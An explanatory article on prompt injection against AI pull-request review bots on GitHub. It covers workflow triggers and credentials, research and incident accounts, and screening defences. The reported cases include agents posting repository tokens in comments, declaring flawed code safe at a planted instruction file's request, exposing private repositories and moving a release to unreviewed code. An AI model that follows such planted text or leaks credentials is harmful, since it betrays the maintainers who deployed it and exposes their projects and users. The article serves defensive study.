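# Prompt-injection defences in AI code-review and pull-request bots

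## How a pull-request review bot works

A review bot uses a language model to read a pull request and post comments or a verdict on it. A pull request is a proposed change to a software repository. It consists of a diff (the lines of code added and removed), a title, a description, commit messages and comments. On GitHub, the main repository host, anyone with an account can normally open a pull request against a public project. An outside contributor, who has no write access to the repository, can therefore submit text that the bot will read.

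Projects use these bots because human reviewers are short of time. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40% of whom named the amount of AI-written code that still needs human review as their biggest software security problem. ArmorCode sells security software, so the figure is better evidence of demand than of the size of the backlog.

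Many bots hold credentials for the repository they review, and text planted in a pull request can steer them. Defences against this fall into four families. Pre-screening decides, by author or content, whether a pull request may reach the model. Content isolation marks, removes or quarantines contributors' text to stop it from acting as an instruction. Least privilege gives the bot only the credentials, tools and network access its task needs. Human confirmation requires a person's approval before the bot runs, before it acts or before anyone merges the code.

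### Two forms of bot

The first form is a general coding agent that runs inside a workflow. A workflow is an automated job that the project defines in a file in its repository and that a pull request or comment triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made component for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running workflows. These components are the Claude Code Action, the Codex Action and the Gemini CLI Action, respectively. Besides reviewing code, the agents can triage bug reports, write fixes and open their own pull requests.

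The best available count comes from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that runs attacks against live workflows. Its GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to the Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to the Gemini CLI Action. The number of active review bots may differ, because a file may belong to an abandoned project or serve some purpose other than review, and one repository can hold several files. For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that call AI-assisted components, from 10,792 repositories. Of the 1,033 components they could analyse, they classed 160 as agents able to do things such as edit files or run commands, and 572 as simpler wrappers that typically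 just return a model's text.

The second form is a hosted review app, such as CodeRabbit, GitHub's Copilot code review or Anthropic's Code Review. The vendor runs the service, and the maintainer turns it on without writing a workflow. Hosted apps have no workflow file, so the kind of code search described above misses them. Outsiders can also see less of how they are set up, because a vendor can keep settings such as the prompt and permissions private, while a public repository shows them in its workflow file.

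### From fork to posted review

Suppose an outside contributor wants to fix a bug in a public project. They copy the repository to their own account (a fork), change the code there and open a pull request against the original, or base, repository. GitHub records this as an event that includes the title and description exactly as the contributor typed them. Wang and colleagues list both among the fields that a workflow can pass to its later steps.

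The event starts the workflow. GitHub assigns each job in it to a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which runs the job's steps. Depending on the configuration, the runner may receive the repository's contents, the pull request's details, the repository token, cloud credentials, keys for publishing packages and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). An ordinary test job uses these in an order the maintainers set in advance, whereas an agent decides at run time what to do with them.

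An early step usually checks out the code, copying it onto the runner's disk. Under the usual pull-request trigger, the copy is the merge commit, which is the project as it would look with the contributor's change applied. The agent can then read whole files rather than just the changed lines, which helps it judge whether a change breaks something elsewhere. However, the working folder then also contains files the contributor wrote. Some of these may be instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads as guidance from the project's owners, so they are a separate entry point for prompt injection.

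Next, the agent's component, the Claude Code Action, checks who triggered the run. By default, it fails the run if that person lacks write access, as our contributor does. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* documents a setting that admits named users without write access, and we assume the maintainer has used it for our contributor. The component then reads the event, fetches the pull request's details, builds the prompt and connects the tools.

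The prompt combines the vendor's general instructions, the maintainer's task, and the contributor's pull-request title, description and code. In the Codex review workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the description goes into the prompt without any cleaning. Even if the component adds labels or dividers, the model receives a single sequence of text, in which only the wording and layout indicate which parts carry authority.

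The model usually calls tools before it answers, for instance to read a file or search the repository. The agent software runs each call, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The Claude Code Action resubmits the whole conversation on every turn, so a sentence from the pull-request description is still in the model's input ten tool calls later. The maintainer determines which tools the agent has. When the Claude Code Action runs in automatic mode with a plain-text prompt, the model has no access to a shell or GitHub's API unless the workflow grants it.

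The finished review can reach the pull request in two ways. In Anthropic's ready-made review workflow, the model calls a posting tool that leaves an inline comment on each problem, or one summary comment if the model found none. The Codex Action returns the model's final message as an output, which a later step in the workflow can post or act on. The second method lets the maintainer check the text before it is used, but it is not a safeguard by itself because a later step may act on the output without any check.

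### Tokens, secrets and the two triggers

A bot that runs in a workflow needs two kinds of credential, a repository token and a stored secret. GitHub issues a new repository token for each job, and the workflow's permissions determine whether the job can only read the repository or also post comments and change code. (The Claude Code Action normally works through Anthropic's GitHub App instead, with read and write access to contents, issues and pull requests.) Maintainers save secrets in the repository's settings, and these last until someone replaces them. The bot's secret is usually the API key used to access and pay for the model. A thief who copies the key can keep using it after the job ends, and even after a maintainer deletes the secret from GitHub, until the key's owner cancels it in their account with the model vendor.

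The trigger, one line of the workflow, mainly determines whether a fork's pull request runs with access to these credentials. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the two triggers differ as follows for a fork of a public repository.

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The pull request's merge commit | The base repository's default branch |
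| Code that the checkout step copies by default | The merge commit | The default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can read and write |
| Stored secrets | Withheld | Available |

When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub withholds secrets and write tokens from `pull_request` runs because the contributor can edit the workflow file. It provides both to `pull_request_target` runs, where the contributor cannot change the workflow. Pull requests from a branch of the same repository normally get the usual token and secrets under either trigger, since their authors already have write access. RunsOn, a vendor of runners, notes that administrators of private repositories can also choose to send secrets and write tokens to runs from forks.

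A review bot needs a secret to call the model and write access to post a comment, and `pull_request` denies it both when the change comes from a fork. The problem predates review bots. GitHub (2021) says it added `pull_request_target` because read-only runs made labelling and commenting very difficult. If a maintainer keeps the safer `pull_request` trigger, the bot can review only insiders' changes. Anthropic's documentation states that its ready-made review workflow on public repositories covers only branches of the same repository. To review outsiders' work automatically, Isbarov and colleagues had to change the trigger of Google's published workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`. A maintainer can also let a comment start the bot, since comment-triggered workflows can run with secrets too. A hosted app avoids the problem because the vendor holds the model key, though the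 app still has whatever access to the repository the maintainer granted at installation.

GitHub has been making the riskier trigger harder to misuse. The accident usually happens when a `pull_request_target` workflow checks out the fork's code and runs it, for example by building it, which gives a stranger's program the project's secrets. Version 7 of GitHub's checkout component, released in June (GitHub, 2026), refuses the common forms of this by default. GitHub has also announced that from 2 December public repositories will block the trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). It had first planned the change for 2 November. Maintainers whose bots depend on the trigger can write such a policy, and their bots will then run with the same credentials as before.

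These measures address code that runs. GitHub advises that a privileged workflow should handle a fork's code only if it inspects the code as data and never executes it. A review bot appears to meet that condition because it only reads the code, but its language model can follow instructions in what it reads, so meeting the condition does not protect the project. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that the boundary weakens even under `pull_request`, because the agent is now the privileged party and a contributor can steer it with ordinary sentences.

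### What counts as prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that a model is given to examine but follows as an instruction instead. In a pull request, this text can appear in the code and its comments as well as in the description. If a description tells the bot to recommend approval and the bot merely reports that it found such a sentence, the attempted injection has failed. If the bot believes a false claim, such as that an existing test already covers the change, that is a more ordinary kind of deception, which also works on human reviewers. In practice the two overlap, since a planted instruction often comes with a false reason for obeying it.

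A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's own user to get past the safety rules that its developer trained into it. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in the material under review, and the victim is the user, here the maintainer who set up the bot and wants an honest review. The injected instruction need not break any safety rule. "Recommend approval" is an acceptable request, and it is a problem only because of who makes it. Prompt injection and jailbreaking can also occur together. Microsoft lists them as separate techniques in an attack that its researchers built in a laboratory against the Claude Code Action. Planted text first took control of the agent, and its wording then got past the model's tendency to withhold a credential.

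Script injection, an older flaw in workflows, targets an interpreter rather than a model. If a workflow pastes a pull request's title into a shell script, the shell can execute part of the title as a command. The attack works only if the attacker's text is valid shell code. Programmers can reliably prevent such flaws by passing the text separately, as a value that the interpreter never parses, as they do with parameterised database queries. Prompt injection relies instead on what Wang and colleagues call "semantic influence", so any wording that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions can work. A prompt also has no separate slot whose contents the model is guaranteed to treat only as data.

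The two flaws can also form a chain. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository that pasted the title and text of each new issue into a prompt and asked the model to choose labels. A second, privileged job then applied whatever labels the model returned. A stranger's text could therefore influence the privileged job through the model's answer, even though the job never received the text itself.

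### Why review is a hard case

A review bot has to read untrusted text, because that text is what it reviews. Many other AI systems can limit their contact with such text. An assistant that answers questions about a company's handbook does not need to open web pages, and one that books meetings can ignore most of what an email contains. Isbarov and colleagues borrow the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. A review bot's designer can reduce its access to private data and its outside communication, but cannot remove the untrusted content.

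The bot cannot solve the problem of prompt injection by ignoring comments and documentation, because checking them is part of a review. One of the five legitimate tasks in the *GitInject* tests concerns documentation that no longer matches the code. Legitimate pull requests also contain many instructions, such as commands in installation guides, error messages with advice to try again, and, in projects that build AI products, prompts written for a language model. A filter that rejects anything resembling an instruction would block much of this ordinary work, and an attacker could still try to evade it by rephrasing.

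## What injected text can make a review bot do

An injected instruction can only make a bot do what the bot can already do, such as leak a key it holds or post a wrong verdict. The defences in later sections must address four harms: credential theft, unauthorised actions, verdict manipulation and running up the owner's bill. A defence that stops one of these may not stop another.

### The four harms

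In credential theft, the bot reveals its repository token or a stored secret somewhere the attacker can read it, such as the review comment itself. Using only a pull-request description, Isbarov and colleagues got GPT-4o mini, running in OpenAI's Codex review workflow, to post the job's live repository token in a comment. The agent's sandbox and network rules had blocked three simpler attempts. Blocking outside connections does not stop theft through a comment, because the bot must be able to publish its review.

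An unauthorised action is any use of the bot's permissions that the project's owners did not ask for, such as relabelling a bug report, editing files, running commands or disclosing private information. One GitInject test used an assistant built on Cline, an open-source coding agent. The text of an issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request) led the assistant to list the owner's private repositories in a reply visible to anyone reading the issue.

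Verdict manipulation requires no credential and works even on a bot that can only read code and post reviews. Isbarov and colleagues submitted a pull request that added a web-security module with a subtle flaw. Without an attack, Claude reported the flaw. When the pull request also contained an instruction file that narrowed the scope of the review, Claude wrote that the flawed code was fine and raised only points unrelated to security. A maintainer would struggle to notice this because the only sign is a missing warning. A human reviewer might still catch the flaw, but a workflow that merges whatever the bot approves would add it to the project.

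The fourth harm is financial. The owner pays for every run, so a stranger can spend the project's money by opening pull requests. Isbarov and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.7 a very long pull-request description. The run cost the owner $1.11 when the model went along with the request. A refusal still cost $0.32, because the model had to read the text first. For 100 such pull requests, they project a model bill of $32 to $111, plus 400 minutes of runner time, if no spending cap or rate limit applies. A company would hardly notice that amount, but a volunteer paying for the key might. They also suggest, but did not test, that a stranger could get the vendor to suspend a project's model key, which would stop the reviews.

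### The entry points

The pull request's title and description are the simplest places to inject text, since the contributor writes them and many workflows paste them into the prompt. Leaving them out of the prompt does not help much if the agent can look them up. *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 post by Daelman for the security vendor Aikido, reports tests of the Claude Code Action with the setting that lets any user trigger it. In those tests, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged repository token, even when the workflow left the attacker's text out of the prompt and Claude retrieved it with its own tools.

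Comments are a separate entry point because people other than the pull request's author can write them. On a public project, outsiders can usually comment on a maintainer's change, so a bot that reviews only insiders' code may still read outsiders' text if it fetches the discussion. Wang and colleagues found a flaw that allowed injection through comments in a workflow of InternLM's XTuner project that used the Claude Code Action. The maintainers fixed it, and it received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A workflow can also pass a model branch names and commit messages, which come from the contributor.

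Attackers can put instructions in the code's comments, documentation and test data, or in text the program prints when it runs. In one GitInject trial, text planted in a new test's failure message reached a bot that repairs failed builds through the job's log. But none of the framework's eleven main attacks puts its instruction in the changed code, so the study leaves this route largely unmeasured.

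An instruction file that a contributor has added or edited is checked out with the rest of the code, but the model receives it as instructions rather than as code to review. The Codex and Gemini command-line tools load AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, respectively, before the model sees the pull request. The Claude Code Action tells the model to read CLAUDE.md and always follow it. A stranger's file therefore carries the owner's authority before the change has been reviewed.

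The Gemini tool also loads custom commands from files in another format, and the Claude Code Action supports custom tools written as programs. Isbarov and colleagues name both as possible entry points but did not test them.

### Flaws in published workflows

Wang and colleagues searched their collection of 13,392 workflows for a flaw they call agentic workflow injection, in which text that an outsider controls reaches a model in a workflow and can influence what the workflow does. Their program reads the workflow files without running them and traces the paths that an outsider's text could take from a field such as an issue's title, through the prompt, to an operation that changes something. It then discards any path that an outsider cannot reach, for example because the workflow checks who triggered it.

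The program reported 519 flaws. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496, which were still unfixed, and the other 343 were previously unknown. Because the researchers relied on manual review rather than live attacks, the results show how many workflows could pass an injected instruction to a model, but not how often a current model would follow it.

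The flaws follow two patterns. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent, the injected text reaches an agent that has tools, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions itself. In the second, Prompt-to-Script, a later step in the workflow trusts the model's answer and acts on it with the workflow's permissions, even if the model has no tools. The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository was vulnerable to both. The firmware repository of Meshtastic, a radio-networking project, had a Prompt-to-Script flaw in a workflow for sorting pull requests, where an attacker could inject text through the title and description.

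Prompt-to-Script was by far the more common pattern, accounting for 419 of the 496 flaws, while Prompt-to-Agent accounted for 103 (26 flaws fit both). Taking away a bot's tools is therefore not enough if a later step acts on what the bot writes. Checking only what goes into the prompt is also insufficient. Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows, and the best of them caught 78 of the 496 flaws, all of them Prompt-to-Agent. The comparison favours their own program because the 496 flaws come from its reports. In a sample of 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, they found 13 real flaws that their program had missed.

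These totals include many flaws that don't involve review bots and may miss some that do. An issue's title or text was a source in 429 of the flaws, and a pull request's title or description in only 50, so most of the flaws concern bots that sort bug reports. GitHub's AI Inference, a simple wrapper that returns a model's text, accounts for 393 flaws, although only 795 of the workflows use it. The Claude Code Action appears in 5,212 workflows but accounts for 13 flaws, most likely because it checks for write access by default and AI Inference does not. Wang and colleagues list only event data as sources, such as titles, comments and commit messages, so their count would leave out a workflow that can be attacked only through the changed code or an instruction file.

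Through the open paths, the workflow could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, in 391 cases and run a command or tool in 307. The researchers chose 187 of the unknown cases to report, all in repositories that seemed to be in use, but found no private channel for a security report in 102 of them. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 replies. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws by the time the paper appeared.

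### Live attacks in throwaway repositories

GitInject tests whether the model follows injected instructions, which cannot be determined by reading workflow files. For each run, the framework creates a new public GitHub repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for the job to finish, records what happened and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven named attacks against five workflows from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), with five runs for each combination of attack, workflow and model. Where possible, they judged success from GitHub's records, for instance by looking for a token in a comment. For verdict manipulation, a language model judged whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked each judgement themselves.

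Running real workflows is slow, but simulations were a poor substitute. Of 69 attack cases run on GitHub, 14 succeeded. The same cases were replayed in three existing test suites that imitate an agent's tools. AgentDojo, the best of the three, predicted only four of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success for eight attacks that fail on GitHub. The other two suites missed all 14. None of the three was built to imitate a GitHub runner, where details such as which credentials are on the disk decide whether an attack succeeds.

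In the trial with the build-repair bot, the attack's success depended on where it was launched from. When it came from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a named release of the software to unreviewed code in all five runs. From an outsider's fork, the job never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks first. The reported results exclude this attack.

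Of the 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, 15 succeeded on at least one of the models tried. That fraction is therefore not the chance that a given attack will work on a given bot. The results below are grouped by entry point.

| Entry point | Aim | Pairings tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Credential theft or verdict manipulation | 7 | 7 |
| Pull-request description | Credential theft or verdict manipulation | 6 | 3 |
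| Pull-request description | Running up the bill | 4 | 4 |
| Issue text | Credential theft or disclosure of private repositories | 6 | 1 |

The next table shows the results by model. It leaves out the attacks that run up bills and two tests on the Cline assistant, and it counts each attack once, however many credentials the attack stole. Models that share a row were tested separately and had the same result.

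| Model | Successful attacks in an instruction file | Successful attacks in pull-request or issue text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused every injected request in ordinary text and followed every one in an instruction file. The content of the requests does not explain the difference. Isbarov and colleagues tested the same two requests by both routes on the seven models that followed injected requests in instruction files, and in ten of the 14 comparisons only the instruction file worked. For example, a request for Google's model key failed on all three Gemini models in the pull-request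 description but succeeded on all three in GEMINI.md. Training a model to distrust pull-request text does not prevent this, because the agent software presents the instruction file as the owner's guidance.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so the model matters as well as the software around it. New releases won't necessarily solve the problem, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both instruction files. The paper also cautions that two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. The results may not apply to the newer models that vendors have since released. A model that resists planted instructions may also still be vulnerable to other attacks. The attack that runs up the bill succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because the agent is only asked to do more work.

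Every combination on GitHub gave the same result in all five of its runs, which is unusually consistent for language models. A follow-up test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether the exact wording was responsible, using two of the attacks, each rewritten in ten ways by another model. All the versions in an instruction file worked and all those in a pull-request description failed. But with only five runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, according to the paper, and a real attacker can make more than five attempts by opening more pull requests.

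The same two attacks also worked from an instruction file on GitLab and Hugging Face, in all five runs on each platform. On Hugging Face, one of them also stole a token every time it was placed in the pull-request description, though this had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The authors suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate a contributor's text from its owner's settings, but they did not test this.

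How far the results apply to a project depends on its settings. Isbarov and colleagues ran the Claude and Codex review workflows under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which normally does not give the model key to runs from forks. Daelman notes that, by default, neither component runs for someone without write access. An outsider can therefore attack such a bot only if its maintainers have changed the settings to let outsiders use it.

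### Demonstrations by researchers

The main case in *PromptPwnd* is a workflow in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. It passed the text of each new issue to an agent that had access to the model key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could edit issues and pull requests. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Daelman filed an issue containing planted instructions, and the agent published the credentials in the text of the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Wang and colleagues found a similar flaw in an example workflow that Google had published with the Gemini CLI Action, and Google has fixed that one too. Daelman also says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but the claim is hard to assess because he does not name them and Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws.

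Comment and Control, an attack published in April 2026, comes closer to code review. The security engineer Aonan Guan developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which is a review bot, as well as Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan put an instruction in a pull request's title, and the review bot posted its own API key as a comment, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

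Anthropic paid Guan $100 for the report, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. None of the three issued a public advisory or a CVE number, so people running older versions may never have learned of the problem. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked one command used in the attack and expanded the security advice in its documentation. Blocking the command closes one way of reaching a key, but the model can still follow instructions hidden in a pull-request title.

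This result does not necessarily contradict GitInject, in which no Claude model followed an instruction in a pull request's text, because the two studies used different Anthropic components and different attacks. Isbarov and colleagues say explicitly that a failed attack does not show a workflow to be safe, so the zeros in the table mean only that four attacks did not work.

### The Cline incident

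In the cases so far, researchers attacked systems to report the flaws. In February 2026, an unknown party attacked a real project, Cline. The project's bot sorted issues rather than reviewing code, but it ran on the Claude Code Action, as many review bots do.

Cline added the bot on 21 December 2025. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, reports that the workflow let any GitHub user trigger the bot and gave the bot a shell to run commands. The bot's repository token could only read the code and write to issues, but its job shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing Cline's software. Someone who took over the bot's job could tamper with the cache and so reach those keys. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within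 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' machines. The version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads by the security company StepSecurity. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found no malicious code.

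The evidence is firmer for the last step of the attack than for the first. Both Cline and the formal advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), state that the publisher used a compromised token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had found. Rizwan describes the prompt injection only as something an attacker could have done, and he does not say who took the token or when. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release workflows, which fits with someone having used the whole route. Prompt injection is therefore the probable cause, but Cline has not published proof that an issue's text steered the bot.

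Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access. Cline has removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles keys for publishing. It now publishes to npm without a long-lived token.

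## Pre-screening: deciding which pull requests reach the model

Cline's bot ran for any GitHub user who opened an issue. Pre-screening would have blocked most of those users before the model read anything. A project can screen by author (who opened the pull request or triggered the run), by form (how large the change is and which files it touches) or by content (whether the text seems to contain planted instructions). A pull request that fails the screen gets no automated review or waits for a maintainer to look at it.

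A project can also screen the agent's output before it takes effect. This is a more concrete task than pre-screening, because an output screen can check for signs of actual harm, such as a key in a comment, while a pre-screen has to predict whether text might mislead a model. But by the time an output screen runs, the model has already read the attacker's text and the owner has paid for the run.

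### Screening by author

By default, the Claude Code Action and the Codex Action screen authors by checking for write access. The Claude Code Action also refuses automated accounts by default. Anthropic's *Security* page marks the setting that admits people without write access as risky, and recommends it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that can only label issues. OpenAI's *Security* page describes similar settings for the Codex Action, which let a maintainer add users, GitHub's own automation account, or other bots listed one by one.

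Few other components have such a check. Only 21 of the 1,033 that Wang and colleagues analysed offer any control over who can trigger them, and among the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. The cloud-security company Wiz reviewed the popular ones in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, and those without a check include Google's Gemini CLI Action, Qodo's PR-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review.

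With these components, the maintainer has to write the check into the workflow. For workflows triggered by a comment, Wiz recommends a condition that lets the job run only if GitHub lists the commenter as the repository's owner, a member of its organisation or a collaborator. This is looser than a check for write access, because a member of a large organisation may lack it.

Pre-screening also depends on whose identity the workflow checks. OpenWrt, a project that makes an operating system for routers, has a *Claude Code Review* workflow that starts when an owner, member or collaborator asks for a review in a comment. Anyone can open the pull request itself. The maintainer's comment in effect approves the run, so strangers can't start the bot and spend the project's money. But once a maintainer asks for the review, the model still reads the stranger's text.

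Author screening takes few resources and does not depend on how an attacker words the injection. It stopped all nine pull-request attacks in the GitInject defence tests, all from accounts outside the trusted list. However, outside contributors, whose work the maintainers know least, get no automated review.

### GitHub's fork block and integrity filter

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a framework in which a maintainer describes an agent's task in plain language and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary workflow. It screens by author when a run starts and again when the agent fetches material from GitHub.

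According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, a workflow that uses the `pull_request` trigger runs only for branches of the same repository, unless the maintainer lists forks to allow. The compiler adds a check that compares the two repositories' ID numbers, so renaming a repository does not affect the rule. A separate check cancels the run if the person who triggered it has less than write access. Maintainers can remove the access requirement, but GitHub calls this high risk in public repositories.

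Even when forks are blocked, the agent can still fetch a stranger's issue or a stranger's comment on an insider's pull request, so GitHub added integrity filtering. A gateway between the agent and GitHub gives each item a trust level and removes items below the workflow's minimum before they reach the model. GitHub defines the levels as follows.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
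| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a public repository's own branches; everything in a private repository; items by trusted users and bots |
| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | All remaining items, including those by people with no history on GitHub |
| Blocked | Items by users whom the maintainer has blocked |

Public repositories have a default minimum of "approved", while private ones have no filter unless the maintainer sets one. A maintainer can raise a single item to "approved" with one chosen label or lower it to "none" with another. If an item has both labels, the one for "none" takes precedence. The gateway logs what it removes, so a maintainer can tell when the bot reviewed a change without seeing the whole discussion.

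Choosing the minimum integrity level for a review bot is difficult. In *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, GitHub's research group suggests "merged" for code-review agents, so that they never read unreviewed outside contributions. That level suits an agent that looks for problems in existing code, but it would stop a pull-request bot from fetching the pull request it was supposed to review. At "approved", the bot can read insiders' changes and any outside change that a maintainer has labelled. GitHub's *Example* workflow for repository maintenance uses the lower "unapproved" level because it needs to read contributors' issues, so it loses part of the protection.

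The filter applies to what the agent requests from GitHub, not to files that a checkout step has already copied to the runner's disk. A maintainer who accepts pull requests from forks therefore should not count on it to remove a planted instruction file. GitHub Next also notes that the filter will rate an attacker's comments as approved if the attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

### When the identity check fails

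Checking whether a person has write access is fairly simple. Automated accounts are harder to screen, and maintainers have good reasons to admit some of them. Many projects use Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, and want its pull requests reviewed like any others.

Wiz found that when a maintainer allowed all automated accounts, the Claude Code Action and the Codex Action both recognised such accounts by name and did not check whether they had any rights in the repository. Anyone can create a GitHub App, which comes with an automated account, so any outsider who created an app could get through. In the Claude Code Action, even a setting that allowed only one named app could fail, because the action compared only names. Wiz also showed that an outsider could make Dependabot appear to be the account behind a run on the outsider's own pull request, which defeated workflows that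 trusted only Dependabot.

OpenAI responded by adding a setting that lists trusted bots by name and by removing Dependabot from its trusted accounts. Its current setting for custom bots does not accept a wildcard. Anthropic changed its documentation to warn maintainers that an allowed bot does not need write access, but maintainers still decide which bots to allow. A public repository that allows every bot may therefore still be admitting every outsider.

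An automated account is not necessarily trustworthy, and even an honest bot can include text written by other people. Dependabot's pull requests often quote release notes from the dependency's developers, who may have no connection with the project that receives them. GitHub's integrity filter nevertheless includes Dependabot and Copilot in its built-in list of trusted bots. Wiz's attack does not show that the filter has the same flaw, because the attack concerned who triggered a run, while the filter checks who wrote an item. But maintainers who rely on the filter should know that text from these bots passes it.

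A more serious case became public in June. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in the Claude Code Action that could let an attacker take over a vulnerable public repository by opening a single issue. Anthropic's own repository for the action used the same workflow, so an attacker could also have reached the projects that depend on the action. According to The Hacker News (2026), RyotaK reported the core bypass in January, and Anthropic fixed it within four days, made further improvements during the spring and rated the issues 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes, but projects that pin the action to an older version do not get them. RyotaK adds that attackers had exploited variants of the underlying misconfiguration before the article appeared.

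An identity check can also fail because of timing. The Claude Code Action can start when someone labels an issue, and it is meant to ignore comments added after the triggering event, so that nobody can add text to a run that has already passed the permission check. Sood, in *Claude Code Action Bug*, reports that version 1.0.185 tied the permission check to one event and the cut-off for comments to another. People with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could therefore inject text. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5. Sood works for CodeAnt AI, which sells a competing review product, but the claim is easy to check because the report gives the exact version of the code.

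No author check helps much against a stolen account. In one form of this attack, thieves use stolen credentials to add malicious workflows. GitHub (2026) now automatically holds workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approves them.

### Screening by form

Size caps mainly limit the owner's bill for model calls. Isbarov and colleagues point out that GitHub limits pull-request descriptions to 65,536 characters and that a workflow file cannot lower this limit. A maintainer who wants a smaller cap must add a step that measures the text before the workflow calls the model. A smaller cap reduces what each attack costs the owner, although the attacker can still open more pull requests. It does little to prevent credential theft or verdict manipulation, because an injected instruction can be a single sentence.

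The size of the cap also matters. GitHub Agentic Workflows limits the cleaned text it passes to an agent to half a megabyte. That is about eight times the longest description GitHub accepts, so the limit would not have shortened the description that ran up the bill in the GitInject tests.

Rules about changed paths can be more precise. For instance, a project can hold back any pull request that adds or edits an instruction file. The workflow must look for such files among the changes and refuse the pull request if it finds one. Starting the bot only when source code changes is not enough, because GitHub's path filter starts a workflow as soon as one changed file matches. A pull request that changes both source code and an instruction file would still get through.

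A rule of this kind also stops honest corrections to the instruction file, so a maintainer has to review them without the bot. The list of paths needs upkeep because the vendor decides which files its agent loads. Isbarov and colleagues observe that vendors keep adding new kinds of files, so a list that is complete today may miss a file that the next release loads. The rule also doesn't help if an earlier merge put a malicious instruction file on the default branch.

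### Screening by content

Content screening tries to detect the injection itself. The simplest version uses pattern rules to find suspicious phrases. A classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of injected and harmless text, scores each text, and the maintainer chooses the score at which to block. A project can also ask a second large model whether the pull request contains instructions aimed at the reviewer. That model can use more context, but it reads the same untrusted text, so the injection can manipulate it too.

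All three let outside contributors keep getting automated reviews, which is their main advantage over author screening. GitHub Next considers them only a partial solution and calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game" that gets harder to configure over time. Isbarov and colleagues suggest that a content filter placed before the agent would stop the attack that inflates the bill, though it would add some time and expense. That seems optimistic, since the filter would have to cost much less than the review and recognise a request for a very long answer as an attack.

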